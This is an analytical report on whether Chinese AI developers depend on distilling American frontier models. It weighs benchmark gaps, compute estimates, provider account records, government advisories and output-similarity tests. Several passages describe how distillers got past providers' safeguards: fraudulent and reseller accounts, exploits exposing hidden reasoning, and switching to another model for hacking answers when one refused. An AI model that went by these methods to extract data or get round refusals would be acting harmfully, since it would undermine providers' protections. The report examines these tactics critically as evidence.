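Since a score can't separate these cases, analysts have looked for other signs of dependence, such as the pattern of a model's strengths and weaknesses. But a developer's own priorities can produce the same pattern as distillation. CNAS acknowledges this, even though it believes distillation matters a great deal. It observes that Chinese models come closer to American ones on SWE-Bench Verified than on ARC-AGI, but says the two explanations produce "identical signatures" that nobody can tell apart without the developer's own models and data.

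The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that also wants stronger action against distillation, is similarly cautious about why the gap has narrowed. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a paper by SCSP, says that "convergence does not establish causation". It acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says that benchmark data alone can't separate them from gains due to distillation.

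scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for when Chinese models began to improve unusually fast. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models have gained faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider that date range a good estimate of when large-scale distillation began, and the same acceleration does not appear on the ECI.

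The dates also fit poorly with the idea that distillation closed the gap. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) reports that American security agencies allege Chinese developers have been extracting outputs since at least late 2024. By SCSP's approximate readings of an Epoch AI chart, the gap on the ECI fell from 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then grew to nine by November 2025. Most of the narrowing therefore came before or near the start of the period the agencies describe, and the gap later widened during that period. Chinese developers may have distilled earlier than the agencies can document, and some trained on web pages that contained American models' answers. But how fast the gap narrowed is a poor measure of how much distillation was going on.

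Progress in cybersecurity is even harder to interpret. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that UK AISI estimates open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. American developers' filters should have made cybersecurity skills especially hard to copy, which is some evidence that distillation doesn't fully explain the narrower gap. But ChinaTalk points out that building an exploit is a form of coding, so a model that learned to program from Claude could have become better at hacking even if its developer never asked Claude about hacking.

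### Estimates from computing power

Another way to estimate dependence is to compare how far behind Chinese developers are with how far behind they should be given their chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has made what ChinaTalk considers the best available estimate of this kind. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. On past trends, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months.

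IFP then used evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1 to estimate that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. This leaves a lag of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI found on its index. ChinaTalk suspects that drafting as a whole recovers somewhat more, because distillation is only one part of it. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

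Others argue more directly by elimination. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that the United States controls about three-quarters of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 15 per cent. He concludes that distillation very probably accounts for "a significant portion" of China's catch-up, because talent and other factors could not overcome that disadvantage alone. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* argues from the 16-fold ratio that China could not keep up without American help.

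These arguments are sensitive to their inputs. Suppose each doubling of the compute ratio adds the same number of months to the lead. If a sixteen-fold ratio gives a 13-month lead, each of its four doublings adds 3.25 months. Elbaum's national shares imply a ratio of only five to one, which would give a lead of 7.5 months. The ten-fold gap that Epoch AI discusses would give 10.8 months.

The observed lag is also uncertain. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found Chinese models to be four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. The table shows how many months remain for distillation and all other factors to explain if the observed lag is seven months, and if it is nine, the middle of his range for private tests.

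| Compute ratio | Expected lead in months | Unexplained if the lag is 7 months | Unexplained if the lag is 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| 10 to 1 | 10.8 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 5 to 1 | 7.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

The 16-fold ratio is probably the most relevant, because it compares the leading developers, whereas Elbaum's shares cover whole countries. But even the six months in the top row include any benefit from efficient methods, copied ideas and chips that the estimate missed, so they don't measure distillation alone. By using R1's results, IFP avoids attributing the whole remainder to distillation, but it has to extrapolate from small student models to frontier models.

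Epoch AI argues that computing power is the biggest factor determining which companies can compete at the frontier. It considers whether a developer with fewer chips could make up the difference by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on their models' outputs. In its view, only invention would give the developer a real chance of overtaking the leaders. It sees little reason to expect the developer to invent faster than they do, because experiments need chips and richer companies can pay more for researchers.

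Copying methods is easier. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But the follower still has to work out which methods matter and then train a new model, and the leaders can copy its methods too. Epoch AI finds distillation the most compelling explanation for how developers with few chips keep up, though not a complete one.

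Epoch AI also tentatively suggests that the capability gap has stayed fairly steady because the compute gap has. If so, the number of chips the follower has will affect its future lag more than its access to Claude will. The illustrative model would also produce a steady lag if the follower kept distilling from a six-month-old teacher and both sides kept improving at the same pace.

### Whether a cut-off would be a temporary setback

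The American government makes the strongest claims that Chinese developers depend on distillation. In a joint advisory of 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency called distillation the "critical core" of their strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Caixin Global reports that the advisory named six developers and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens. Extraction on that scale would show that the developers found the data useful, but not what they would have done without it.

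CNAS offers evidence that Chinese developers had few alternatives to distillation. It quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts". It also points out that China has no well-developed equivalent of the American companies that hire experts to write training data or build tasks for reinforcement learning. CNAS infers that Chinese developers may depend on distillation for data that their American rivals can buy.

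The blog Interconnected starts from the same shortage and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Its author visited most of the leading Chinese developers, and one team told him it had tried Chinese data suppliers and found the quality poor. He sees distillation as a shortcut around this problem, but he doesn't think the problem is a hard one. A data industry needs little capital or technology compared with the machines that make advanced chips, so he expects companies to build one if there is demand. He thinks that if the leaders ended distillation for good, it would be "a temporary setback for some labs".

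He thinks the setback would be worse for independent companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax than for those inside large technology groups, which have data from their other businesses. When he wrote, Anthropic had not publicly accused any of the large groups of distillation. It has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, according to ChinaTalk. If the accusations are accurate, these groups still had an incentive to distil despite having plenty of their own data, though they might cope better than the independent companies without it.

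There is also a technical argument that the follower would recover quickly. If a teacher helps mainly at the start of post-training, as Lambert thinks, the follower has to replace only that first step. It can sample many answers from its own model, keep the best and train on those. R1-Zero shows that reasoning can develop without copied traces.

The weak point in this argument is the computing power a follower would need to replace distillation. Hindustan Times reports that American developers now devote more than half their computing resources to reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower that distils gets some of the results without doing all of that computation. If it lost access to its teacher model, it could hire experts to replace some of the data, but replacing the rest would take computing power it lacks. Interconnected makes a persuasive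 case that a Chinese data industry could grow, but a much weaker one that this industry would replace everything developers get from distillation.

In the illustrative model, a cut-off could slow the follower substantially, but only temporarily. Suppose the leader ends all access, the follower keeps the answers it already has, and each side's own research adds 14 points a year. I rises at that rate while T stays at 153. With s at 0.7, the follower's score rises by only 4.2 points a year until I reaches 153, about seven months later. After that, the old answers make no difference, and the follower's score rises by 14 points a year again.

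The follower returns to its normal pace after the setback, but by then it is 15 points behind the leader instead of 9.4, and the lag stays at about 13 months instead of eight. Whether it seems to have recovered can therefore depend on whether one measures its speed or its distance from the leader.

The follower would do better than this if its distilled model helped it write training data or speed up its research, because its own capability would then rise faster. It would do worse if it also lost access to chips. The dispute is about how fast the follower can advance after the cut-off, which its score before the cut-off doesn't measure.

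### Paired training runs

The most direct test would be the pair of training runs that CNAS describes, one with the distilled data and one without. These runs would be expensive, and outside analysts also lack the Chinese developer's base model, its private training data and the distilled answers, whose records are scattered among several American companies.

Comparing a run that used distilled data with one that left it out would exaggerate the follower's dependence on distillation, because a real developer would spend the money it saved on something else. A better experiment would add a run in which the developer replaced the distilled data with the best alternative available for the same money and computing power, such as answers from human experts or from its own models. The difference between that run and the distilled one would come closer to what the follower would lose if it lost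 access to the API.

The answer would also go out of date. CNAS expects a rival's model to differ greatly in value as a grader between problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve and those that take 10 million. Interconnects judged in early 2026 that Claude had become an unusually valuable teacher of agentic skills, but expected the advantage to shrink within months as other models caught up. CNAS recommends smaller controlled experiments with several methods and model sizes. These could at least show whether s shrinks or grows as the student approaches the teacher's size.

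### When the leader withholds a model

A leader can limit distillation by keeping its best model private for longer, without closing any accounts. ChinaTalk argues that if American developers delayed each release by six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the real gap might not shrink.

The illustrative model gives a roughly similar result. If the delay is six months longer, the follower's teacher is 12 months old instead of six, and T is 146 instead of 153. The follower then scores 145.7, 14.3 points behind the leader's best model, and the real gap grows from eight months to about 12.

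Outsiders would now see a top score of 153 from the leader, because its model that scores 160 is still private. The public gap would be 7.3 points, or just over six months. The delay would make the follower look closer while it was falling further behind.

Elbaum proposes giving the American military exclusive use of some new models before their public release. He cites an existing framework that allows the government up to 30 days' early access. In the illustrative model, a 30-day delay sets the follower back about three weeks. According to Interconnected, delayed or restricted releases will probably change little, because some Chinese developers don't need distillation.

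Two episodes in 2026 resembled withholding a teacher model, but neither lasted long enough to show what a follower could do alone. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave only limited access to it. About two months later it released Fable 5, which scores almost as high. The newer model is probably a smaller one distilled from Mythos Preview, scaling01 thinks. In the illustrative model, a two-month delay would lower the follower's score by about 1.6 points, much less than the uncertainty in a typical ECI score.

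On 12 June, the Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone, Hindustan Times reports. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 the next day, far too soon for the ban to have affected it. Moonshot announced Kimi-K3 on 16 July, 37 days after Fable 5 came out. If Moonshot distilled Fable 5, as Kratsios alleges, it had little time to do so, and older models would have been more important to Kimi-K3's training.

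### The restrictions of autumn 2026

A better natural experiment began in the autumn, when Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences and started to close an exploit, found in August, that had exposed their models' hidden reasoning. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data harvested by distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. The share of attempts in which OpenAI's testers could recover hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to below one per cent.

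This cut-off was only partial. Customers can still see a coding model's actions, such as the commands it runs and the files it edits, even when its reasoning is hidden. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary, and student models trained on the reconstructions improved greatly. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

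By late November, there were signs that the safeguards were having an effect. Z.ai had not released its next flagship, GLM-5.5, as planned that month. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the safeguards were partly to blame, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Another source said that they had also slowed Moonshot, which was turning to Google's and Meta's models for training data. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced Kimi-K3's performance, attributing it to changes in the model's architecture.

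These reports are the most direct evidence so far that followers depend on particular teachers, but they come from unnamed people and don't separate the effects of the safeguards from those of other causes. GLM-5.5 has about three trillion parameters, four times as many as the model behind Z.ai's latest release, so its size alone could easily have made it late. On 19 November, a new American rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.

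Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of the year, about a month late, before the chip rule threatened to delay it until early 2027 or beyond. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to at least 12 if it loses all its overseas computing power. Nobody gave a comparable figure for the delay caused by the safeguards. This favours Epoch AI's emphasis on computing power, although losing some access to teacher models is a milder test than losing all access to foreign chips.

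Moonshot's switch to other teachers also limits what anyone can infer about distillation in general. Suppose the follower in the illustrative model moves to a teacher three months behind the one it lost. Its score falls by about 2.5 points, or two months of progress, whereas losing every teacher would eventually set it back almost five months. The safeguards could therefore have a small effect even on a follower that depends heavily on distillation.

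Benchmark scores from November don't show what Chinese developers could do alone. Tom's Hardware reports that the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In July, Kimi-K3 was three points behind the leader, but since then Artificial Analysis had changed its method and American developers had released stronger models. The article suggests the lag could reach nine months, but this is an estimate of the restrictions' possible effect.

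It was also too early for a clear result. In the illustrative model, three months after a complete cut-off, the follower would score about 2.5 points less than with continued access, which is half the width of Kimi-K3's interval. The difference would peak at 5.6 points only after seven months, and a developer that releases a flagship every six months would have released one or two flagships by then.

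ByteDance could provide a useful comparison because its founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI division, Seed, from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven, a Chinese outlet paraphrased him as saying that copying Claude would help ByteDance close the gap but make it difficult to surpass the leader. If Seed obeyed the ban, the new safeguards should have had little direct effect on it, while the chip rule could have affected Seed and its rivals alike. Seed's progress relative to Z.ai's and Moonshot's would then give some indication of how much those two depended on American models. The comparison would be imperfect because ByteDance is much richer than either and may suffer less from the chip rule. Analysts would also need to know when Seed stopped distilling and whether its newer models still learn from older distilled data.

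## What providers' account records show about distillation

The companies that run the leading models can sometimes tell from their account records whether a follower queried those models and what it asked. Test scores can't show either. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all published allegations based on such records, and American security agencies added their own.

Even a complete record of queries wouldn't explain a benchmark gap by itself. Anyone who uses one to argue that distillation narrowed the gap has to establish four links:

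1. Someone sent queries of the kind a distiller would send.
2. The developer in question was behind them.
3. The developer trained its model on the answers.
4. The training raised the model's scores.

### What a provider can see

A provider can usually keep a copy of every prompt it receives and every answer it produces. It also knows which account sent each prompt, when and from which network address, and how the customer paid. Over several weeks it can see which accounts act together and how they react when it bans some of them or releases a new model.

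Account records show how someone collected answers, but not what they did with them. Evidence from the follower's model, such as similarity between its outputs and the leader's, may show that the leader's text got into the training data, but it doesn't establish who put it there or how they obtained it.

Providers can rarely tell from a single prompt why it was sent. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with transparent reasoning, which any customer might send. Anthropic becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A company whose business is testing models could produce a similar pattern, so repetition alone is weak evidence of distillation.

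Attempts to obtain hidden reasoning are stronger evidence of distillation. Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a developer that sent over 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to get Claude's reasoning, and then used the few that worked in a larger campaign. This is hard to explain as ordinary use.

Providers' figures also cover only the traffic that they noticed and could trace. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there typically go through resellers whose accounts are in other names. Some customers use services that keep no record of their prompts. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) said that the leading American companies had had "mixed success" in their efforts to detect misuse in general.

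### The allegations and their figures

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent a letter about DeepSeek to the House of Representatives' select committee on China. The News quotes OpenAI as saying that DeepSeek employees had written code to query American models and collect the outputs for distillation. According to Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI also claimed that DeepSeek was using the results to train the next version of R1.

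Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) came out the same day. According to TechInformed, Google reported a cluster of more than 100,000 prompts meant to make Gemini reveal its reasoning.

Anthropic has published the most figures. In February it said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had made over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes a June letter to American lawmakers in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation. The September report names seven Chinese developers: these four, Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime. The table gives Anthropic's figures for each developer where it published them. The daily averages are calculated from the dates, counting "between May and July" as all three months.

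| Published | Developer | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | – | 150,000 | – |
| February | Moonshot | – | 3.4 million | – |
| February | MiniMax | – | 13 million | – |
| June | Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| September | Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| September | Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
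| September | DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| September | Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| September | Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two figures for Alibaba overlap by about five weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The totals are also a poor guide to who was distilling most, because they cover periods of different lengths. Alibaba's September total is over 12 times DeepSeek's, but its daily average is less than twice as high.

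On 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun in their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), and said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. OpenAI later said that it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), published on 3 December.

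### Tracing queries to a company

Anthropic says it identified the developers named in its February report with "high confidence", using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that had seen the same activity. The accounts it attributes to DeepSeek sent synchronised traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used their metadata to trace them to specific researchers. Metadata from another group of accounts matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

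The evidence on MiniMax includes the timing of its traffic, which matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Timing is weaker evidence than a link to named staff, because many customers switch to a new model on its first day. A few employees might also use Claude for their own work without their employer's involvement, but they would not plausibly produce millions of exchanges.

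Shared accounts make the figures less certain. Anthropic found that some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Uren points out that resellers serve students, professors, programmers and hobbyists as well as AI developers. Suppose a reseller's accounts send ten million requests, and a developer that is distilling makes two million of them. A provider that attributed all ten million to the developer would overstate the developer's activity fivefold.

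Anthropic may well have separated the requests, since repeated prompts and metadata can distinguish one customer from another. But neither of its reports explains how it divided shared traffic or gives a false-positive rate for its attributions. Its account totals are also hard to reconcile. Anthropic linked more than 25,000 accounts to Alibaba in its June letter, but its September report describes two main pools, one with nearly 5,000 accounts and the other of unstated size. Both reports could be right, because they cover different periods, but outsiders can't check.

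Account records can also understate how much a developer has collected. Anthropic alleges that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and that MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company to collect its customers' exchanges. A developer could therefore train on millions of Claude's answers without sending any queries itself, and an investigator who looked only for the developer's own accounts would find nothing.

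Providers have good reasons not to publish raw account records. The records contain customers' private data, and revealing how a provider identifies distillers would help distillers avoid detection. Outsiders therefore have to trust providers when they accuse competitors.

The three agencies may have independent intelligence, which would make their advisory valuable corroboration, but some of its details are unconvincing. They write that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3. R1 came out in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, so GPT-5 can't have helped to train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. They also list gpt-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI released that model with open weights, so Moonshot could have downloaded it.

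Anthropic's account also doesn't corroborate the advisory's claim about Kimi-K3. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant Claude Fable 5 data" to train it, but Anthropic reports only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Anthropic describes only Z.ai as targeting Fable, and says most of the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The agencies may know something that Anthropic left out.

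### The replies

The published replies mostly don't address the account records. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's letter. Moonshot denied that distillation produced Kimi-K3's performance, but this concerns only the fourth link. Moonshot could have queried Claude and trained on the answers, and still believe that this made little difference. It issued the denial in July, before Anthropic published its more detailed allegations.

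China's Ministry of Commerce called the advisory groundless and without legal basis, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. It also defended distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese developers. Chinese officials had made a similar defence at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu in July, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation in The Straits Times. Defending distillation in general doesn't show whether a particular company used fraudulent accounts.

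Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026), an AFP article of 27 July, reports that Beijing has made the reverse accusation. Proving it would require the same four links, and would not rule out the American allegations.

The American government has not yet imposed sanctions over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, would be "on the table" for companies whose distillation amounted to theft. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not listed any Chinese open-weight developer on these grounds.

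### Whether the answers entered training

Anthropic says that Alibaba saved Claude's reasoning, converted it into data for supervised fine-tuning and used it to help train three generations of its models, Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Anthropic doesn't explain how it knows this. A record of queries would not normally show how the answers were used, because the training takes place on the developer's own computers.

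Developers may also have used Claude to build their training systems. Anthropic says that SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then start and monitor training runs. Z.ai allegedly sent reasoning traces it had already collected back to Claude to be cleaned up for training, processing 770,609 exchanges this way in ten days. Asking Claude to turn its own reasoning into training data is fairly clear evidence that a developer intends to distil it.

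Such requests would be strong evidence that a developer prepared the answers for training, but weaker evidence that it used them to train a model it released, because developers run many experiments and discard a lot of data. Anthropic has not published the requests, so outsiders have to trust Anthropic's description of them even to draw the first conclusion.

The exchange counts also include many exchanges that were not training data. Anthropic attributed three million exchanges to Z.ai over the same ten days, most of them for cleaning up outputs Z.ai already had. Alibaba allegedly used Claude to develop its internal software and its reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training, but Anthropic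 doesn't say how many.

That last allegation matters more directly for benchmarks. If a developer sometimes answers its customers with Claude, anyone who tests its model through its API may be scoring Claude. DeepSeek allegedly did the same for some users of coding tools such as Claude Code, and evaluators often run agentic coding tests with such tools. Anthropic has not connected the practice to any published score. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 should be unaffected, because CAISI ran those models on its own servers.

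The best public evidence that American models' answers entered Chinese training data comes from Chinese sources. Reuters reviewed more than 300 academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with GPT-4o mini. They then further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

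Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese for smaller Qwen models. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the delivery company Meituan described training a small model on GPT-4o's plans for coordinating AI agents.

In these cases the people who did the training described the third link themselves, so it doesn't have to be inferred. But the models they trained were research projects or small versions, and the teachers were OpenAI's older models. The papers make it more believable that the same organisations would distil for their flagship models, but they don't show that Claude's answers went into Kimi-K3 or Qwen 3.7. One of Reuters' sources said Chinese developers have themselves asked Beijing's industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised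 collection of training data begins. That suggests the distinction matters to them in practice.

### Whether the training raised scores

The volumes are large enough to matter for fine-tuning. Lambert estimated in Interconnects that the exchanges Anthropic attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax in February came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. The fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, the open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained the smaller models distilled from R1 on 800,000 samples. If each sample were 8,000 tokens long, they would total 6.4 billion tokens, and Lambert's estimate would be 23 to 62 times that.

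The number of tasks behind Alibaba's 151 million exchanges depends on what Anthropic counted as an exchange. An agent that takes 50 steps to complete a task may send 50 requests, each repeating most of the earlier text. If Anthropic counted every request, the 151 million exchanges could represent about three million tasks. That is roughly four times the number of samples used to train the models distilled from R1, whereas the raw count is almost 190 times that number.

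The agencies refer to billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Taken literally, that is about 1,000 tokens per exchange, a tenth of Lambert's lower assumption. If the exchanges in Anthropic's February report were that short, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected about 16 billion tokens. That would still be a useful amount for fine-tuning, but the difference in assumed exchange length shows how uncertain any estimate of the volume is.

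Lambert also calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". A developer has to fit the answers into its training process, and some teacher models' outputs make the student model worse. The agencies skip the fourth link when they infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of these companies' development. A developer can collect far more data than it uses, especially when resellers offer it at a steep discount.

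Anthropic offers more direct evidence from its own research, in which it says distillation produced significant gains in coding, reasoning and agentic tasks with fewer exchanges than the developers had collected. This is plausible given what DeepSeek and others achieved with small datasets. But Anthropic has not published the experiments, so nobody else can see which student models it used, how strong they were beforehand or how many points they gained.

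People with inside knowledge disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side gave figures that would settle the disagreement.

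Account records add to the evidence from held-out tests by showing what the follower asked. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi prompted Claude with conversations between their own models and real users. A follower that trains on such material is learning from its users' real requests, so its gains may extend beyond well-known benchmarks. However, the campaigns concentrated on coding, reasoning and agentic work, all of which feature heavily in popular indices.

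The records also suggest that a distilled model may be capable in areas where its teacher refuses to help. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai allegedly tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and turned to another American company's model, using the older Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the answers. Anthropic also claims, again from unpublished research, that a distilled model can gain dangerous skills in cybersecurity or biology even when the collected answers contain little about them. If either claim is right, good results in cybersecurity don't show that a follower developed the skill without a teacher.

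If a provider has kept the answers its API returned, an auditor with access to both companies' data could search for those answers in the follower's training data and establish whether each model was trained on them. Training a smaller version of the model with and without the answers could then show roughly how many benchmark points they added.

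## What similarity between two models' outputs can show

Outsiders can rarely see a provider's account records or a rival's training data, but anyone can send two models the same questions and compare the answers. If a follower trained on the leader's outputs, its model (the suspect model) may have picked up the leader's name, phrasing, preferences or mistakes. These similarities are evidence of distillation only if independently trained models would be unlikely to share them.

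### Models that name the wrong maker

Some models name another company when asked who made them, possibly because their training data contained conversations in which that company's model introduced itself. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency by asking eight models about their developer, its location and its technology. The researchers used software to vary the prompts in ways that might get past the models' training about their own identity, and another model checked the answers against the facts.

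In about 25 per cent of attempts, outputs from DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen-Max falsely identified the model as another known model. About a third of Qwen-Max's false identifications involved Claude. Outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao contained almost no false identifications. But some of the prompts contained words that could suggest an identity. When Lee and colleagues excluded those prompts, DeepSeek-V3's rate fell to 7 per cent.

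The measure also does badly on a known case of distillation. Microsoft designed Phi-4 to learn from GPT models' outputs, but the model mostly named Microsoft, or Microsoft together with OpenAI, as its developer. Fine-tuning can easily teach a model who made it. The base version of Qwen2.5-72B claimed a false identity in 21 per cent of attempts, and the fine-tuned version almost never did. The test can therefore miss heavy distillation, and it can also wrongly flag a developer that has never queried a rival but neglected to teach its model who made it.

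A model may also name the wrong developer because it was trained on ordinary web text, which includes many answers written by other companies' models. *Just Ask* (2026) reports that 11 of 41 models named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), models that got their maker wrong mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, as you would expect from either distillation or web text. The leaders' own models have made similar mistakes. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin when asked in Chinese, and few people would conclude that Google had distilled Wenxin.

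A model's correct answer about its identity is no evidence against distillation either. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, so misidentification may be becoming rarer regardless of what developers train on.

### Phrasing, grammar and layout

A model's style is harder to remove from its outputs than its name. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 11,000 responses each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained a classifier on most of the responses and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.9 per cent when the researchers shuffled the words, and 73.1 per cent when they kept only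 the layout, such as headings, lists and bold type. It was 91.8 per cent when they translated the responses into Chinese, so the models also differ in what they say.

Sun and colleagues then showed that a student inherits its teacher's style. They fine-tuned base models from Meta and Google on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT. A classifier's accuracy at telling the two models' outputs apart fell from 96.5 to 59.8 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When they fine-tuned two copies of one Qwen model on answers from different teachers, a classifier could tell the copies' outputs apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

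The inherited style can survive later training. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a grammatical profile of each candidate teacher by replacing each word with its part of speech and counting sequences of three to five. Their method, SCOUT, measures whether the suspect model is unusually close to one candidate, compared with how close the candidates are to each other. They tested it on two of the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and on 12 models that various groups had trained further from those two. SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all 14 on each of four sets of prompts. An older method that also uses grammatical patterns identified R1 as the teacher of nine of the 12 further-trained models on mathematics prompts, but only one on conversation prompts.

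SCOUT also correctly cleared the two base models that DeepSeek had started from. But two models make a very small control group, and both came out before R1, so they could not have picked up its style. A harder test would be a current model that was not deliberately distilled from R1 but had a lot of R1's text in its web training data.

Style classifiers also go out of date. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Sun and colleagues' classifier on texts from five model families. Its accuracy was 99.6 per cent on similar texts but fell to 65.3 per cent on new subjects and newer versions of the models. Ko and colleagues' own method, which learns how each family writes and picks the one most likely to have produced a text, reached 74.3 per cent. It also identified the known teacher of every distilled model they tested.

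### Kimi-K3 and Claude's style

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant results on current models in *Frontier models need only one text*. They gathered stories, news articles and opinion pieces from 34 models, then asked five leading models who had written each text, without giving them a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much better than the other two, naming the right developer for about 98 per cent or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

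All three attributed at least 89 per cent of the texts by Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude. They attributed most of the texts by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max, xAI's Grok 4.7 and two MiniMax models to GPT.

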